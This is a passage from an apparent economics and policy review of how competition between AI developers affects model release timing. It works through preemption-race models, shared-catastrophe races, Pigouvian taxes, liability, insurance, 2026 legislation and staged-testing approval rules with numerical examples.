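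A developer with no rival waits to release its model until growth in the model's value slows to 10% per unit of time. This happens at t = 2.40, when quality is 0.91 and the release has a discounted value of 0.715.

Two developers could both wait until 2.40 and split the market, earning 0.358 each. But if one released a moment earlier, it would get 70% of the market, worth 0.50. Knowing this, the other would plan to release earlier still, and so on. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that, with two firms, the threat of preemption brings the first date forward only until leading is worth exactly as much as following.

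Once its rival has released, the follower has no reason to hurry, so it waits until 2.40 and takes 30% of the market with a good model, which is worth 0.215. Leading at time t is worth 0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)), which reaches 0.215 at t = 0.38. Each developer would rather follow before 0.38 and lead after it, so one releases at 0.38 with a model of quality 0.32 and the other releases at 2.40. Releasing so early cancels the whole benefit of the leader's larger market share, so both earn 0.215, which is 40% less than the 0.358 they would have earned by waiting together.

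Qi describes the outcome differently, with both developers releasing at 0.38. This can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither could do better by changing its plan, because each would earn 0.153 and either could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40 instead. An earlier lemma in the same draft rules out simultaneous release at any date before 2.40, and Qi mentions random choices "to handle the simultaneous case" in the appendix without working them out. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014), a refereed study of when firms invest, assumes that if two firms try to move at the same instant, chance decides which one succeeds, and the other can then reconsider. In that analysis, two firms never invest at the same time.

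The error makes the draft overstate the damage. Qi measures harm as the square of the model's distance from perfect quality, which is 0.46 for a release at 0.38 but less than 0.01 for one at 2.40. Two releases at 0.38 would give society a total of −0.59, compared with 0.70 if both came at 2.40. With one early release and one late one, the total is close to zero. That is still a large loss compared with two late releases, but about half of what the draft reports.

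The socially best date in this example is 2.64, only a little later than a lone developer's 2.40, so competition causes nearly all of the gap. In Choi and colleagues' case, most of it came from harm the developer didn't pay for. The results differ because Qi's analysis assumes that a model becomes safer through the same improvements that customers pay for, so a developer without rivals has its own reasons to make the model nearly harmless. That assumption may be fair for errors that annoy users, but it is less plausible for a model that helps its users attack other people, since fixing that fault doesn't make the model more attractive to the customers who would exploit it. A charge for harm may not be enough when rivals are close. In the example, a tax equal to the harm moves the leader's date only from 0.38 to 0.78.

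The early date depends heavily on the leader's market share. If the first to release got 60% of the market instead of 70%, it would release at about 0.72, and if it got 90%, at about 0.08. Qi also assumes that these shares don't depend on quality, so a follower with a model nearly three times as good still gets only 30%. Neither developer can improve its model after release. Real developers update their models, and customers switch when a much better one appears, so the example probably exaggerates how much a developer could gain by releasing such an unfinished model.

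Not every race has to go this way. Fudenberg and Tirole show that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms may adopt late, which is the best outcome for them, and neither has a reason to move first. The case of k = 0.6 in the table is similar. Qi's assumptions exclude it because they make even a momentary lead worth an extra 20% of the market.

A developer that is well ahead also has less reason to rush, because its rival poses less of a threat. Suppose the rival's model improves only half as fast. The rival would then be willing to release first only from about 0.62 onwards, so the faster developer can wait until just before that date and earn 0.30 instead of 0.215. Qi concludes the opposite, that a frontrunner races harder because it knows the slower developer can't credibly release first.

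### More than two developers

Qi argues that each extra rival brings the release date forward. The first developer to release keeps 70% however many rivals it has, and the rivals split the remaining 30% equally. More rivals therefore make following less attractive, so developers are willing to lead sooner. In the numerical example, the first release would come at 0.38 with two developers, 0.17 with three and 0.11 with four. If this is right, a competition authority that brings new companies into the market also makes releases more dangerous, which Qi calls the concentration paradox.

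The result depends on how the followers share the market. In Qi's version, a firm gains nothing by coming second instead of third. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler study firms choosing when to invest in a new technology as its cost falls. In their model, each firm's profit depends on how many others have already invested, and strong competition for the later places can remove the incentive to be first.

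Suppose a firm earns 10 a week while alone in the market, 9 when it is one of two, and 3 when it is one of three. Every firm wants to avoid being third, so competition for second place is intense and the second firm invests early. Being first would bring an extra 1 a week only until the second firm arrived, which isn't enough to cover the higher cost of investing earlier still, so the first two firms invest at the same time. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that clusters of simultaneous investments can be any size and come at any point in the sequence.

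Fudenberg and Tirole found that their result about equal payoffs doesn't generally carry over to markets with more than two firms. So there is little reason to assume that more rivals always lead to earlier release. They may do so where the winner takes most of the market and the other firms all get about the same as each other. Where second place is nearly as good as first, an extra rival could mainly speed up the followers. Choi and colleagues analyse only two developers, but their second fault could also appear with more, since each developer would have more rivals to learn from.

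### Rivals who would suffer the same disaster

In the analyses so far, an unsafe model harms its own developer but not the rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a disaster that would harm both rivals equally, whichever caused it. The rivals, for instance the United States and China, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do every kind of human mental work.

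The first to deploy spends I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each rival D. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the expected payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. But the leader expects a net gain only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Within it, both rivals would rather deploy first than second, although even the leader expects a net loss.

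Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system is safe, deploying it costs 10, and a disaster would cost each rival 100. The race is then irrational for both rivals at prizes between 12.5 and 37.5. At a prize of 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. If a disaster cost each rival 1,000 instead, the upper limit would rise to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore widens this range without making leading any less attractive relative to following. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that refrains from attacking avoids the war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

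The argument depends on the follower's payoff above, which assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. If neither deployed, each would get zero, which is better than losing 6. Tan discusses earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that both sides can stably hold back when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, and that once it is under way each side has to take the other's acceleration as given.

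The disagreement is therefore about how sure each side is that the other will deploy. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, a rival should deploy first if it believes there is more than a 30% chance that the other will deploy if it waits. If the disaster would cost 1,000, that threshold rises to 93%. The prospect of a larger disaster does deter deployment, unless each side is almost certain that the other will go ahead anyway. A limited disaster, or "warning shot", could also slow the race by making each side less sure that the other would continue, although Tan claims it would not because the prize would be unchanged.

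Tan adds that the problem is worse when a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because it then has a further reason to go first. That reason is worth D, the cost of a disaster, times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If the developer puts its own chance of being safe at 80% and the rival's at 70%, a disaster cost of 100 adds 10 to the value of leading, which in the example is enough to cover the cost of deployment. The developers most worried about a disaster may therefore be in the greatest hurry, if they think their own systems are safer than their rivals'. Two rivals can both have this motive, even though at most one can be right about whose system is safer.

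This may not apply much to ordinary model releases. The loser gets nothing in the example above, and Tan expects something close to that for AGI, but leads among released models have so far typically lasted only weeks. Tan compares the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the best date to later research, which explains why rivals might deploy when they shouldn't, but not how much too early. Tan also says the result holds for more than two players but doesn't formally prove it. One remedy in the paper is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. This works because it puts a cost on the leader that the follower doesn't share.

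### What the record shows

If competition brings release dates forward, developers should spend less time on testing as rivals catch up. Qi reports that testing time has shrunk, quoting unnamed industry sources who said that models were "released to the public without a lot of holding time" and that managers overruled employees who asked for delays. The draft gives no reference for either statement, so both are weak evidence.

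The published dates are consistent with the theory that developers release sooner when rivals are close behind. Outside experts began probing GPT-4 about seven months before its release, while some evaluators of later models had only weeks or days. GPT-4 also kept its lead much longer than the models that followed, so OpenAI may have taken its time in 2022 because nobody was close behind.

But these figures don't measure the same thing. Seven months is the time from when outside experts were first recruited to release, while the later figures are how long a single evaluator had with a model. None of them includes the developer's own testing, which may have grown. Developers now release models more often, so each one may differ less from the last and need fewer new tests. They can also reuse tests they had to invent for GPT-4, and run many of them automatically. Shorter testing could therefore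 be more efficient or less careful, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. Developers in a close race also sometimes stop a release because of their own tests, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Qi's figures on the time between releases are harder still to interpret. GPT-3.5 came 29 months after GPT-3, and GPT-4 only four months after GPT-3.5. But outside experts were testing GPT-4 before OpenAI released GPT-3.5, so the four-month gap doesn't measure how long either model took to develop or test. Qi also cites Epoch AI's count of more than 30 very large models from 12 developers by mid-2025. With 12 developers instead of three, new models appear more often even if each keeps to the schedule it would have followed alone.

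The other piece of evidence is a cluster of releases. According to Qi, four leading developers released models within six days in November 2025. The draft dates xAI's Grok 4.1 to 17 November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 24 November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to between 12 and 24 November. These releases span between seven and twelve days, not six, and Qi gives no source for the dates.

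Once the error about simultaneous release is corrected, the two-developer example predicts one early release and one much later, not this cluster, which Qi calls "precisely the equilibrium prediction". Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler find that clusters can occur among three or more firms when successive places in the release order earn similar profits. They also list causes of clusters that other economists have proposed, such as coordination failures, products that become more valuable when others adopt similar ones, and firms that take a rival's move as a sign that the time is right.

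Some likely causes of clustered releases are specific to AI. Developers buy the same new chips at about the same time, so they may finish training at about the same time. They may also want to launch before the end of the year. A developer that responds to a rival's launch within days must already have had a model nearly ready. It may have been holding that model back until a rival launched, in which case the cluster would be a sign of waiting.

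Chance could also explain much of the clustering, depending on what counts as a release. If four developers each released five notable models a year on random dates, all four would release one within the same 12 days about once in 14 years. With ten releases a year each, this would happen nearly every year. Judging by their version numbers, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.1 were updates to existing models, which suggests that the higher count is fairer.

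Statements by the companies are more direct evidence that they watch their rivals. Qi recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources from other planned products to speed up the response. This doesn't show that OpenAI released anything before it was ready, because adding people to a project can bring its release forward without reducing testing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories continued. This is the reasoning in Tan's analysis, where a developer that waits gains no protection because its rival will go ahead regardless. But a company that wanted to release sooner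 for profit would have reason to give the same explanation.

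## Taxes and liability for harm

A developer that had to pay for the harm its model did to other people would have a reason to delay release while more work could reduce that harm. A government can make it pay through a tax, or through liability, under which courts order it to compensate the people it has harmed. If there is only one developer, and it judges the risk correctly and can afford to pay, the right liability makes its best release date the same as society's. In practice, developers and regulators disagree about the risk, developers have rivals, and a disaster could cost more than any company owns.

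### How a charge moves the date

Suppose a developer loses 15 for each week it delays releasing a finished model, and nobody else loses anything from the delay. Releasing now would cause expected harm of 100 to other people. More testing would cut that by 30 in the first week, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. Without a charge, the developer releases now. If it must pay for the expected harm, each of the first two weeks of testing saves it more than the 15 it loses by waiting, but the third saves only 10. It therefore releases after two weeks, which is also the best date for society.

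How much a charge delays release depends on how much it falls with each week of waiting. A fixed fee of 100 would not delay release, because the developer would owe the same amount whenever it released. It would either release now or drop the model altogether.

The government can charge the developer after the harm happens, for the actual damage, or at release, for the damage the regulator expects. Economists call both charges Pigouvian taxes. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, the developer expects to pay the same either way.

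### Testing on some of the users

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares the two charges when the parties disagree. The paper, last revised in May 2026, has not been peer reviewed. It considers one developer over two periods. In the first, the developer can sell its model to everyone or only to a limited group. A limited sale may reveal how harmful the model is before everyone else gets it in the second period, so it is a form of pre-release testing. The developer can withdraw the model after the first period.

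Let v be what a user pays per period, H the harm that one person's use does to everybody else per period, and N the number of potential users. A test on m users reveals the harm with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes the answer certain and α is less than 1. If v is at least as large as the expected H, society should want everyone to have the model at once. Otherwise it should want a test on

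m = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

users, up to a maximum of κ. If the two periods count equally, Λ is the gain per user that society expects in the second period from knowing the answer, divided by the loss per user that it expects during the test. The full version has another term for the harm that reaches the developer itself, which is tiny when the population is large.

Suppose there are 100 million potential users, each paying $10 per period. The harm per user is either zero or $40. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects $20 of harm for each $10 of benefit. Learning is certain only if everyone uses the model, and α is 1/2. The expected loss per test user is $10, and the expected gain per user from learning whether the model is harmful is $5, because there is a 50% chance that it is harmless and worth $10. The best test then has 6.25 million users, and society's expected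 net gain is $62.5 million. With no charge, the developer would sell to everyone in both periods, and society's expected loss would be $2 billion.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a charge equal to the realised harm solves the problem if the developer shares the regulator's beliefs. In the example, the developer would expect to pay $20 per user and would choose to test on 6.25 million users without being required to. The regulator would only have to measure the harm afterwards.

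### When the developer is more optimistic

If the developer puts the chance of harm at 10% instead of 50%, it expects to pay only $4 per user, so it sells to all 100 million people at once. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $500 million, even though the developer pays for all the harm and withdraws the model if it turns out to be harmful.

Smaller disagreements matter too. At 40%, the developer would test on 25 million people instead of 6.25 million, and the extra harm would cancel out all of society's gain from the test. Below 25%, it wouldn't test at all.

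Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the rest of society. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who accepts that the risks are real but believes "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The assumption doesn't hold for everyone in the industry, since Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong as high as 25%. But when several developers have similar models, the most optimistic one will tend to release first, so the assumption may fit the developer whose release date matters most.

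The regulator could instead charge the developer for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate of $20 per user. The developer would then lose $10 on each sale in the first period, whatever it believed about the harm, so it would no longer sell to everyone. It would still run too large a test, on about 20 million people, because it is 90% sure that the test will show the model to be harmless and so expects a bigger reward from learning the answer than society does.

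To correct this, the regulator needs to add a charge equal to the difference between what the developer and the regulator expect to gain from the test. In the example, that charge is $100 million for a test on 6.25 million people, on top of the $125 million for expected harm. The developer then chooses the right test size.

But the regulator can calculate the extra charge only if it knows that the developer puts the risk at 10%. If it asks, the developer can claim to believe the risk is 50%, avoid the extra charge, and test on 20 million people. By its own estimate, the developer ends up $140 million better off than if it had told the truth. The regulator therefore can't rely on what developers report, because they gain by overstating the risk.

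The table shows society's expected result in each case, by the regulator's estimate.

| Charge | Developer's estimate of the risk | Users in the first period | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 100 million | −$2 billion |
| Realised harm | 50% | 6.25 million | +$62.5 million |
| Realised harm | 10% | 100 million | −$500 million |
| Advance, at the regulator's estimate | 10% | 20 million | +$22.5 million |
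| Advance, corrected for the developer's belief | 10% | 6.25 million | +$62.5 million |

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that both charges fail when beliefs are private, but the charge for realised harm does much worse here. It lets the developer sell to everyone, while the uncorrected advance charge still makes the developer test first.

### One rate for every developer

A regulator that can't observe developers' beliefs has to set the same tax rate per user for all of them. This causes no difficulty in the second period, when the regulator sets the tax at zero if the test has shown the model to be worth releasing and otherwise takes all the revenue, so that no developer has a reason to sell.

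In the first period, the right tax rate depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. Suppose half of developers put the risk at 50% and half at 10%. A tax of $20 per user would make the cautious half run the ideal test, while the optimistic half would need a tax of $28. The best single rate is about $25, at which the cautious developers test on too few people (2.8 million) and the optimistic ones on too many (9 million). This rate is closer to $28 because optimistic developers change the size of their tests more when the tax changes, so getting the rate right for them matters more.

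In this example the single rate costs society little. The average result is about $58 million, compared with $62.5 million if each developer ran the ideal test. The loss would be larger if developers' beliefs varied more, or if one group's tests were more dangerous than another's.

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer that a regulator limit the size of the test directly and then decide whether to approve the model. They note that a tax could have the same effect if it took all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong test size, but that would be a size limit enforced through the tax system.

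These comparisons measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer were right that the chance of harm is only 10%, immediate release to everyone would bring an expected gain of $1.5 billion. A test on 6.25 million people would bring only about $260 million, because it would probably reveal nothing and the regulator would then keep the model off the market. The charge for realised harm would have let the developer go ahead with the release. Whether to charge before or after harm occurs therefore depends largely on who judges the risk better. Guerreiro and colleagues say that charging afterwards works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two don't disagree much.

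Harm to users can widen the gap between the developer's release date and the socially best one. In the main version, users pay less for a model that they expect to harm them. If they ignore the harm, such as weaker memory from relying on a chatbot, the developer can charge the full price, and a tax on harm to other people doesn't cover the harm to users.

### What a tax can't do about a rival

With two developers, a tax must also offset the advantage of releasing first. In Qi's example, each developer pays for the harm its model does at release, in proportion to its market share. The tax delays the first release from 0.38 to 0.78, still far from the socially best date of 2.64, but the delay raises the first model's quality from 0.32 to 0.54 and cuts its harm by more than half.

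The tax makes an early release less valuable, so leading becomes worthwhile only later. But the first developer still gets 70% of the market and the second 30%, and the second pays almost no tax because its model is nearly harmless by the time it releases. A lone developer paying the same tax would wait until 2.54, so the race causes almost all of the remaining gap to the socially best date of 2.64. Qi also gives 2.64 as the lone developer's date, but the draft's formulas give 2.54, because the tax charges each developer only for its share of the harm while the welfare calculation counts the harm of both releases in full.

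Charging each developer for the whole harm of its release would delay the first release only to 0.87. By the same formulas, Qi's tax would have to be more than 100 times the harm to delay it to 2.64. The second developer would then wait until about 4.0, which is far too late.

Qi calculates that the tax nevertheless closes 54% of the gap in welfare. In the draft, Qi again assumes that both developers release at the earlier date, but the share is about the same if one releases at 0.78 and the other waits. More than half the benefit comes from less than a fifth of the delay because quality improves fastest at the start. So even a tax that doesn't end the race may be worth having, at least if early testing removes most of the harm.

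A charge can stop a race if only the leader pays it. Tan adds a private liability of this kind to the analysis of two rivals who would both suffer the same disaster. If the loser of the race gets nothing, a rival prefers leading to following when the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)P)/π

where I is the cost of deployment, π the chance that the system is safe, and P the payment the leader owes if it is unsafe. In the earlier example, where the chance of safety was 80%, a payment of 100 raises the prize at which the rivals start racing from 12.5 to 37.5, exactly where the leader would have broken even without the payment.

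The payment must be due before the disaster, because afterwards, in Tan's words, "there will be no one alive to pay out". Tan suggests that the trigger should be something measurable, such as deployment without a safety certificate, just as some bonds that insure against cyberattacks pay out when an incident meets a set definition. The formula includes the payment only when the system is unsafe, so the certifier would have to recognise an unsafe system in advance. If the leader were certain to lose the money whenever it deployed without a certificate, a payment of 20 would have the same effect as one of 100.

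### Harms too large to pay for

Liability can't make a company lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer expects to lose at most $10 billion, so it takes account of only a tenth of the expected harm. In practice it may take account of less, since much of a developer's value depends on what investors expect it to earn, and that value would collapse after a disaster. A small developer with few assets has even less to lose.

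Guerreiro and colleagues analyse a stricter limit, under which a developer can't pay more than its sales revenue for the period. In the example, this caps the payment at $10 per user. A developer charged afterwards keeps $10 per user if the model is harmless and nothing if it is harmful. It expects to gain $5 per user, so it sells to everyone, even though Guerreiro and colleagues assume it agrees with the regulator about the risk.

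Charging in advance works better under this limit, but only in the second period. If the risk is still 50% after the test, the regulator's $20 charge takes all of the $10 in revenue, so the developer gains nothing by selling. In the first period, the limit makes testing too cheap. The developer breaks even on its test users and still learns whether the model is safe. It therefore keeps adding test users as long as they add information, which in this example means testing on everyone.

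Liability payments also come late and cover only part of the harm. If a developer discounts future costs at 10% a year, a payment seven years from now counts for about half as much as one today. If only half of the victims could also prove that the model caused their losses, the developer would count about a quarter of the harm when choosing a release date. Courts can add interest or raise damages, but they can't easily identify the cause when an attacker used several companies' models or when the harm is spread over millions of people. Guerreiro and colleagues say these problems favour measures taken before release.

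### Insurance and deposits

A government could require every developer to buy insurance before it releases a model. The insurer could then compensate victims, and the developer would pay for the risk in advance through its premium. If a month of extra testing cut the insurer's estimate of the chance of a $10 billion claim from 2% to 1%, a fair premium would fall from $200 million to $100 million. The developer would wait if the delay cost it less than $100 million. This works only if the insurer sets a premium for each release, because an annual premium for the whole company would barely affect the release date of any one model.

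Insurance also offsets some of a developer's optimism about safety, because the premium depends on the insurer's beliefs about the risk and not the developer's. It probably has to be compulsory, since a developer that thinks its model is safe will find the premium too high and not buy insurance.

Insurers may not want to sell AI insurance, however. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for what AI systems do, describes how AI insurance could develop as cyber insurance did, from broad, expensive policies to specialised ones that require and reward particular security measures. But insurers need to estimate how often claims will come and how large they will be. They can do this for faulty customer-service bots, which fail often, but not for a disaster that has never happened.

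According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but catastrophic risks are "another story". Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 *Financial Times* report that major insurers were trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. Both can be true for a while, since old policies may cover AI because nobody thought to exclude it.

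Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, has proposed that developers alone should be liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, without proof of fault and up to a limit. The limit makes the risk easier to insure because the insurer knows the most it could lose. But the developer pays nothing for harm above the limit, so the premium reflects only part of the danger.

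A simpler option is a deposit, which the developer pays before release and gets back later if nothing goes wrong. The money is then available without waiting for a court to collect it, but the deposit can't be larger than what the developer can raise. A deposit also doesn't correct a developer's optimism about safety, because a developer that is sure its model is safe expects the money back and counts only the lost interest as a cost.

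### The law in late 2026

The United States relies mostly on existing law to address harm after it happens, including tort law, consumer protection law and rules for particular industries. Several proposals in Congress would increase developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply parts of the federal law against hacking to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, also reports that both operators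 and developers would be liable.

The bill could affect release dates even though, as MeriTalk describes it, it doesn't mention them. A developer that released an agent before finishing its safeguards would take a legal risk that it could reduce by waiting. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies should develop responsibly "or face prison time". That threat matters for the problem of limited assets, since an executive can go to prison even if the company can't pay. But the bill covers only hacking, and courts would decide what counts as "reasonable", probably years after the release.

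On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers are most likely to ignore losses to third parties because, unlike customers, third parties can't respond by refusing to buy. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for addressing catastrophic AI risks (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

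The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans, which leaves the Democrats short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, could also veto whatever passes. Lau, Frame and colleagues consider the form of the legislation unclear and think the states may act faster.

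A tax would have an easier route through the Senate. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, although the president can veto those too. But the recent proposals they list, all of them American, have little to do with when a developer releases a model:

| Proposal | What the company pays on |
|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders' American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Its stock, once |
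| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for an AI tax | Not settled, with attention to data centres' energy use |
| Virginia's tax, which state lawmakers have approved | Electricity used by data centres |

A one-time tax on stock is the same whether a company releases its next model in March or in June. A tax on electricity gives companies a reason to use less power, but data centres also run during a delay. These proposals mainly aim to share the gains from AI or to pay for its side effects, such as higher electricity bills near data centres. Faivre and Cen do include catastrophic risk among the harms that might justify a tax, and they argue that taxing AI companies could pay for regulators' testing and expertise, which could help with release dates indirectly.

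Of the ideas Faivre and Cen collect from other economists, a tax on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, is closest to the tax Guerreiro and colleagues analyse. It would begin when customers started using the model and grow with the number of users. But it would affect the release date only if the rate differed between models and fell as tests showed a model to be safer. A government would also have to stop companies from avoiding the tax by releasing first in another country.

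The European Union relies more on rules that apply before release, including bans on some uses and supervised trials, but it has also tightened liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, damage to property or loss of personal data can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

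The revised directive could encourage haste because it covers only products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer with a model almost ready in November had a reason to release it before the deadline. The effect was probably small, because companies replace their models every few months and the directive doesn't cover harm to businesses or to society at large, such as an attack on a bank or the spread of disinformation.

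## Required tests, approval, standards and waiting periods

The effect of a charge for harm depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, which a regulator can't see. To avoid this problem, the regulator can control the release itself by limiting a test to a certain number of users, refusing approval, setting a minimum standard or imposing a wait. But it then has to judge the model before release, which is harder than measuring the damage afterwards.

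### A limited test, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator compares a user's benefit from the model with the harm it expects that use to do to other people. If the benefit is at least as large as the harm, the developer may release the model to everyone. Otherwise, the developer may sell the model only to a limited number of test users. In the second stage, the regulator reviews the test results and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

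In the earlier example, where 100 million people would each pay $10 for a model with an even chance of doing $40 of harm per user, the regulator would limit the test to 6.25 million users. That gives a 25% chance of learning whether the model is harmful. If the test is inconclusive, the regulator orders a withdrawal. The model therefore reaches the whole public only if the test shows it is harmless, which has a one-in-eight chance of happening. That chance of a $1 billion gain is worth $125 million, and subtracting the test's expected cost to society of $62.5 million leaves the net gain of $62.5 million.

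Unlike a single tax rate, the limit leads optimistic and cautious developers to the same test size. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 10% and one that puts it at 50% both want to sell to more than 6.25 million people, so both stop at that limit. The regulator doesn't need to ask what they believe, and neither gains by lying about it. The rule also works when a developer couldn't afford to pay for the damage from a disaster. It is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator will still want to follow it when the test is over.

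However, a limit can't make a developer test on more people than it wants to. If the developer in the example must also pay for all the harm, and puts the chance of harm at 70%, it would test on only about 700,000 people. Adding full liability to the limit therefore brings back the problem of private beliefs if some developers are more pessimistic than the regulator, though Guerreiro and colleagues assume that none are.

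Regulators already run limited trials in other industries. The UK's financial regulator introduced a "sandbox" in 2015, in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. The United States and Germany have similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. These programmes show that limited trials are practical. However, a failed financial product mostly hurts the customers who bought it, while an AI model that helps people carry out attacks can hurt outsiders even when few people have it.

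### What the regulator has to get right

The regulator must choose the size of the test, but small mistakes cost little. In the example, a test half the ideal size would still bring society $57 million, and one twice the ideal size $52 million. A test four times the ideal size would cancel the gain.

Misreading the test result is much more expensive, because society loses $3 billion if the regulator approves a harmful model by mistake. The gain from testing would disappear if the regulator mistook a harmful model for a harmless one in one case out of six.

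The regulator could also misjudge the risk before the test. If it puts the chance of harm at 50% when the true figure is 80%, the test would cost society $87.5 million on average, while selling to everyone in both periods would have cost $4.4 billion. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger can therefore still prevent most of the damage. If it overestimates the danger, the public loses the benefits of a model that was probably safe.

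Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the test result. In practice, the developer chooses the users and keeps the records. It could pick 6 million office workers, whose use would reveal little about what criminals might do with the model. A regulator would need to limit the number of users, have a say in who they are, and have access to the records.

If nobody can undo a release, the regulator decides once, allowing the release only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could still offer the model as a hosted service first, which would give the regulator a test result before the irreversible step.

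Letting a regulator reconsider its approval isn't always desirable. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects on others become clear only after they begin. They work out when a regulator should commit not to reconsider its approval. Separating two merged companies is usually much harder than switching off a hosted model, so the case for reconsidering approval is probably stronger for AI. That case weakens once many businesses have built products on the model.

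### When the developer pays for the tests

In the two-stage rule, the only downside of testing is the harm done to other people. Real tests also take the developer's money and time, and it may give up on the product. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) analyses a firm that pays for tests before launch, after which everyone continues to learn from the product's use. Under the best plan, the firm abandons the product if the evidence becomes bad enough, launches it if the evidence becomes good enough, and withdraws it if later evidence is bad enough. An unregulated firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so it launches immediately and never withdraws.

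If the firm receives the whole benefit of a good product, full liability makes it choose all three cutoffs correctly. If other people receive part of the benefit, lower liability can make the firm withdraw the product at the right time, but the firm still pays the whole cost of testing, so it tests too little and launches too early.

The earlier example with a liability of 5 shows why. That liability made the developer's payoffs half of society's, so the same choice was best for both, but testing had no cost besides the delay. Now suppose the risk is 0.25 and the tests cost 0.4. Society's expected payoff is 0.6 from testing first and 0.5 from immediate release, so the developer should test. But the developer's expected payoff is only 0.1 from testing first and 0.25 from immediate release, so it releases immediately.

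A regulator could instead rely on the power to order a withdrawal, which lets the firm keep everything it earned before the order. Henry and colleagues find that when testing is cheap, the firm launches later under this power than under a liability that leads to withdrawal at the same point. Collecting more good evidence before the launch postpones the day when bad evidence might force the firm to stop.

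Under approval regulation, the regulator decides when a product may launch and when it must be withdrawn, but the firm decides how long to keep testing. If a good product would benefit other people only a little, the firm tests for too long, because it hopes to win approval and wouldn't pay for the harm a bad product caused. Henry and colleagues recommend adding liability in that case. If a good product would benefit other people a lot, the firm gives up too soon, so the regulator should remove liability and make both approval and continued sale easier.

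They argue that regulation roughly follows this pattern. Drugs bring large benefits to the public, and liability for approved drugs is rare. Aircraft makers face a greater threat of liability and easier approval. A drug takes 12 years on average to get from pre-clinical testing to approval in the United States, while the tests for the Boeing 737 MAX took less than two. But two of those aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, so regulation that fits the theory may still be bad.

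An AI model may be more like a drug or more like an aircraft in this respect, depending on how much its users gain beyond what they pay. Nobody has measured that gain for any new model. Henry and colleagues also assume that harm continues until the firm withdraws the product. If the danger is one large disaster, learning after the launch may come too late to prevent it.

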